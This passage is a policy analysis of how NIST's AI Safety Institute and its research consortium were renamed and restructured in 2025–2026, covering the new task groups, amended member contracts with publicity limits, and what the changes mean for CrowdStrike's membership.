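According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the plan a few days before the institute's first renaming was still to keep "safety" in the name, and an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change favourably in *Commerce Transforms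 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The center was still called CAISI in July 2026, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in office. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The next name, CAISSI, seems to have had no separate announcement, but NIST was using it by November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft guide. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, and "uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

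Much of the center's work is similar to the institute's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity. The center also looks for back doors in adversaries' systems and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American companies abroad.

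None of this altered CrowdStrike's contract, which was with NIST and covered only the consortium's research. The consortium and CAISI stayed connected, and in slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) included the consortium's "290+ organizations" among CAISI's partners.

### A different purpose

Well before the consortium changed its name, it lost its original purpose, which was to help NIST carry out Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order on the day he took office, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the new order as a reversal of "harmful Biden Administration AI policies". The consortium continued after the repeal because its members had contracts with NIST under a template that ran until 2029, but no order in force required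 the tasks they were helping with.

In early March 2025 NIST sent the members an updated research agreement. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The administration wanted to rid AI of what it called "ideological bias". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) said that this directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

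"Responsible AI" was one of the two main themes of CrowdStrike's 2024 announcement, and the company's counsel used the phrase to explain what the company hoped to achieve. If CrowdStrike signed the 2025 agreement, it accepted the removal of that phrase. The public record does not show whether it signed, or how many other members did.

A change of vocabulary does not have to stop the research. Someone who tests whether a model helps criminals write malware can call the work security instead of safety. A study of whether a hiring tool treats applicants of different races equally is harder to rename because it measures fairness. CrowdStrike worked mostly on security, so it probably had less to lose than many of the universities and civil society groups.

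The administration gave the consortium a new mandate in America's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions, and NIST counted over 25 that named NIST directly. One was to "convene the NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST adopted ten months later.

The plan takes most of that item from NIST's 2023 notice but omits the end. In 2023, NIST wanted new metrics to encourage the development and "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially for highly capable systems. The plan's version ends at "the development of AI". NIST (2026) used "the development and use of AI" when it reissued its invitation in the Federal Register.

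The significance of half a sentence is easy to overstate, but the new wording could affect how some projects are justified. A project on whether models deceive their users was plainly within the 2023 purpose. Under the 2026 wording, its supporters would have to argue that it helps people develop or use AI, which should not be difficult.

The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, published a commentary likening the plan's approach to top-down censorship. That criticism concerned the framework and the rules for federal purchases of AI. It does not readily apply to the consortium, where one of the new task groups lists misinformation among the problems to solve.

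### The six task groups

NIST announced the renaming on May 29, 2026, and explained it as a sign of the group's "newly expanded goals". The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also wanted it to help build an "evaluation ecosystem" for AI, support science that uses AI, and promote the use of American systems. Six task groups would do the work:

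1. AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft: writing early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Private standards bodies would then take the drafts further.
2. Annotation for AI Risks & Validity: building a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for an existing NIST evaluation program.
3. AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods: finding the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
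4. Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL): reducing misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in language models. NIST would work on this with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.
5. AI Documentation Cards: preparing templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
6. Chemical and Biological Security: restarting an earlier group that shared ways of evaluating AI in these fields.

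None of the six is mainly about cybersecurity, although it is one of 13 focus areas that PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists in its summary of the Federal Register notice. The list also includes high-security data centres for AI and privacy engineering, which is the closest match to CrowdStrike's other theme from 2024. NIST expects the activities to broaden, so a cybersecurity group may come later. For now, the old groups on red-teaming and on safety and security have no direct successors.

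CrowdStrike would probably be most useful in BENGAL. That group's list includes leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack, and prompt injection, which CrowdStrike already tracks, can involve both. But the group aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis, which is quite different from protecting customers' computers. The group on evaluation methods would be a reasonable second choice. No public source places CrowdStrike in any of these groups, or in any of the five groups of 2024.

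According to PolicyRisk's summary, NIST and eligible members will do any research related to national security in separate groups, with extra security requirements and with NIST alone deciding who takes part. This could affect a security company, since the groups might let a few trusted members help with the model tests that clause 4.6 of the original template excluded. NIST had not yet set the requirements in May, and it is not clear whether the amended contract keeps the exclusion.

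The press focused mostly on the removal of "safety" from the group's name. The National (2026) led with it, and FedScoop saw a continuing "trend away from safety" that had begun with the institute. The name and stated purpose did move away from safety, but it is harder to judge whether the work did. NIST kept a group on chemical and biological dangers and one on assessing risks, and "susceptibility to attack" is a safety problem by most definitions. However, no group in the new structure has the general job of attacking AI systems to see how they fail, as the red-teaming group did.

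The consortium may also have had little safety work left to turn away from. The May notice described its research as "ongoing", but two months later NIST wrote that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the consortium had been mostly idle.

### What existing members had to sign

CrowdStrike did not have to apply again. According to NIST's announcement, existing members "must" sign an amendment to their contracts, but according to the Federal Register notice of the same day, they "may be asked" to sign. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that signing was required. By the end of July, NIST had sent a draft amendment to every original member with an active contract. It did not publish a deadline or explain what would happen to a member that refused, although the original terms let NIST end any member's participation on 30 days' notice.

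The contract must name every person who contributes on a member's behalf, including anyone who helps only informally or for a short time. New team members have to wait until NIST returns a fully signed amendment, so a CrowdStrike analyst could not join even one call before then. NIST should therefore have a precise record of who represents CrowdStrike, although the public does not.

The amended contract also tightened the rules on publicity. Under the original contract, members could use an approved statement without asking and had at least some room to seek approval for other wording. The amended contract limits what they can say about the consortium to three sentences. The first describes the company as "collaborating" with NIST on a new measurement science for "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The second is the usual disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse products,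 and the third refers readers to the Federal Register. Members may also repost what NIST has published, but they must send it drafts of opinion articles and similar pieces for clearance. NIST promised "appropriate action" against members who go beyond these limits.

To use only the approved text, CrowdStrike would have to cut almost all of its 2024 release about the consortium. It would have to remove "Founding Member" from the headline, because the approved text does not include the word "member". It would also have to remove the prediction that the group would advocate for responsible AI, and Drew Bagley's account of what CrowdStrike hoped to do there. CrowdStrike could still praise Falcon in a separate press release. It is less certain that it could put that praise next to the three approved sentences, but the warning about endorsement would at least be on the same page.

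The new rule should prevent misunderstandings about endorsement, but it also stops members from volunteering useful facts. Booz Allen announced the three working groups it would start with, and the University of South Dakota published a page on who would do its research. Both go beyond the approved text. NIST doesn't publish such details, so outsiders lose one of the few ways to learn what a member does. A better rule would have let members name their task group and lead researcher, since neither would be advertising.

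### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some officials took to it with enthusiasm. When a reporter asked in November whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, the Homeland Security Secretary first corrected the term, an exchange that Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

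NIST changed many of its pages. Its general page on AI, first published in 2017, nine years before the order, is titled *Super intelligence* and was last edited on September 30, 2026. In its invitation to new members, updated on October 20, the consortium now asks for help with "a measurement science for super intelligence". The consortium's name still contains "AI", as does the statement that members must use, so a company that changed the statement to match the president's vocabulary would, strictly speaking, depart from the approved text.

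NIST is using the word for the same systems it called AI in August, although the word usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human's. The new wording therefore doesn't mean that CrowdStrike now belongs to a group that studies such an intellect.

NIST's invitation lists eleven areas of expertise, including "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses in chatbots, agents and other AI systems that an attacker could exploit. A security company might have this expertise, and the item is more clearly relevant to one than any of the six task groups' titles. Red-teaming and fairness, which NIST asked for in 2023, are no longer on the list. Applicants answer the same three questions as before, which NIST estimates will take about five minutes.

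### The list of October 2026

NIST also updated its list of members on October 20. The list has 190 entries, including the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and three universities that appear twice under different names. NIST had reported more than 290 members in March and more than 280 in May. Roughly a third had therefore left, or more if any of the 190 are new.

CrowdStrike is on both the first list and the 2026 list. Three other companies that sell security, Cloudflare, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, are only on the 2026 list. They could have joined at any time after February 2024, and the consortium grew by about 80 members in its first year, so their presence does not show that the new purpose attracted them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download, and Databricks, which sells data and AI software, are among those missing from the 2026 list.

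Booz Allen and BABL AI are also missing from the list, although both had given outsiders more evidence of taking part than CrowdStrike has. Staying on the list therefore did not depend on how much a member had told the public about its work.

Some members may have refused to sign the amendment because they objected to the consortium's new direction, but there are also more ordinary explanations for the missing names. Robust Intelligence is no longer listed, but Cisco bought the company in 2024 and is still a member. NIST's instructions for the amendment cover mergers, name changes, typing errors and out-of-date lead researchers, any of which could delay a signature for months. A member might also have let its contract lapse because the one employee who cared about it had left. Other organisations are still on the list but easy to overlook, such as Thomson Reuters, which is listed as West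 Publishing Corporation.

NIST told members to sign an amendment, and five months later it published a much shorter member list that included CrowdStrike. The most likely explanation is that CrowdStrike signed and many others did not. However, NIST has not explained how it compiles the list, which may include members that are still negotiating their amendments.

CrowdStrike's entry is weaker evidence that the company has done any work for the consortium, because NIST still lists only the names of organisations. The list doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's researchers attend BENGAL meetings regularly or have attended nothing since 2024.
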